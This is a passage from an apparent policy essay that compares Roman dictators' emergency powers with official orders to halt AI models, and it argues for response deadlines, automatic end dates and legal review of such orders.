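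The same applies when the person with the power to act doesn't answer. The senate had no deadline for Fabius to answer in 310 BC, but a modern rule can require an answer within hours, since messages arrive at once and can include the evidence.

Rome's reliance on voluntary resignation does not carry over to AI halts. A dictator won credit by leaving early, but an official who lifts a halt is likely to be blamed if the model later causes harm, while the company pays for any delay. Even an official with no wish for power might therefore keep a halt in place long after the evidence for it had gone. An automatic end date deals with this better than a duty to lift the order once the danger has passed, because it makes the official justify continuing the halt rather than ending it.

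The early dictators' good record also does not show that one person can safely hold a halt power. Those dictators depended on other people's cooperation. A halt order needs much less of it, since a company may obey a letter the same evening, as Anthropic did in June. An official who misused the power would meet resistance only from people with the legal authority to review the order, so a law has to create that authority before anyone uses the power.
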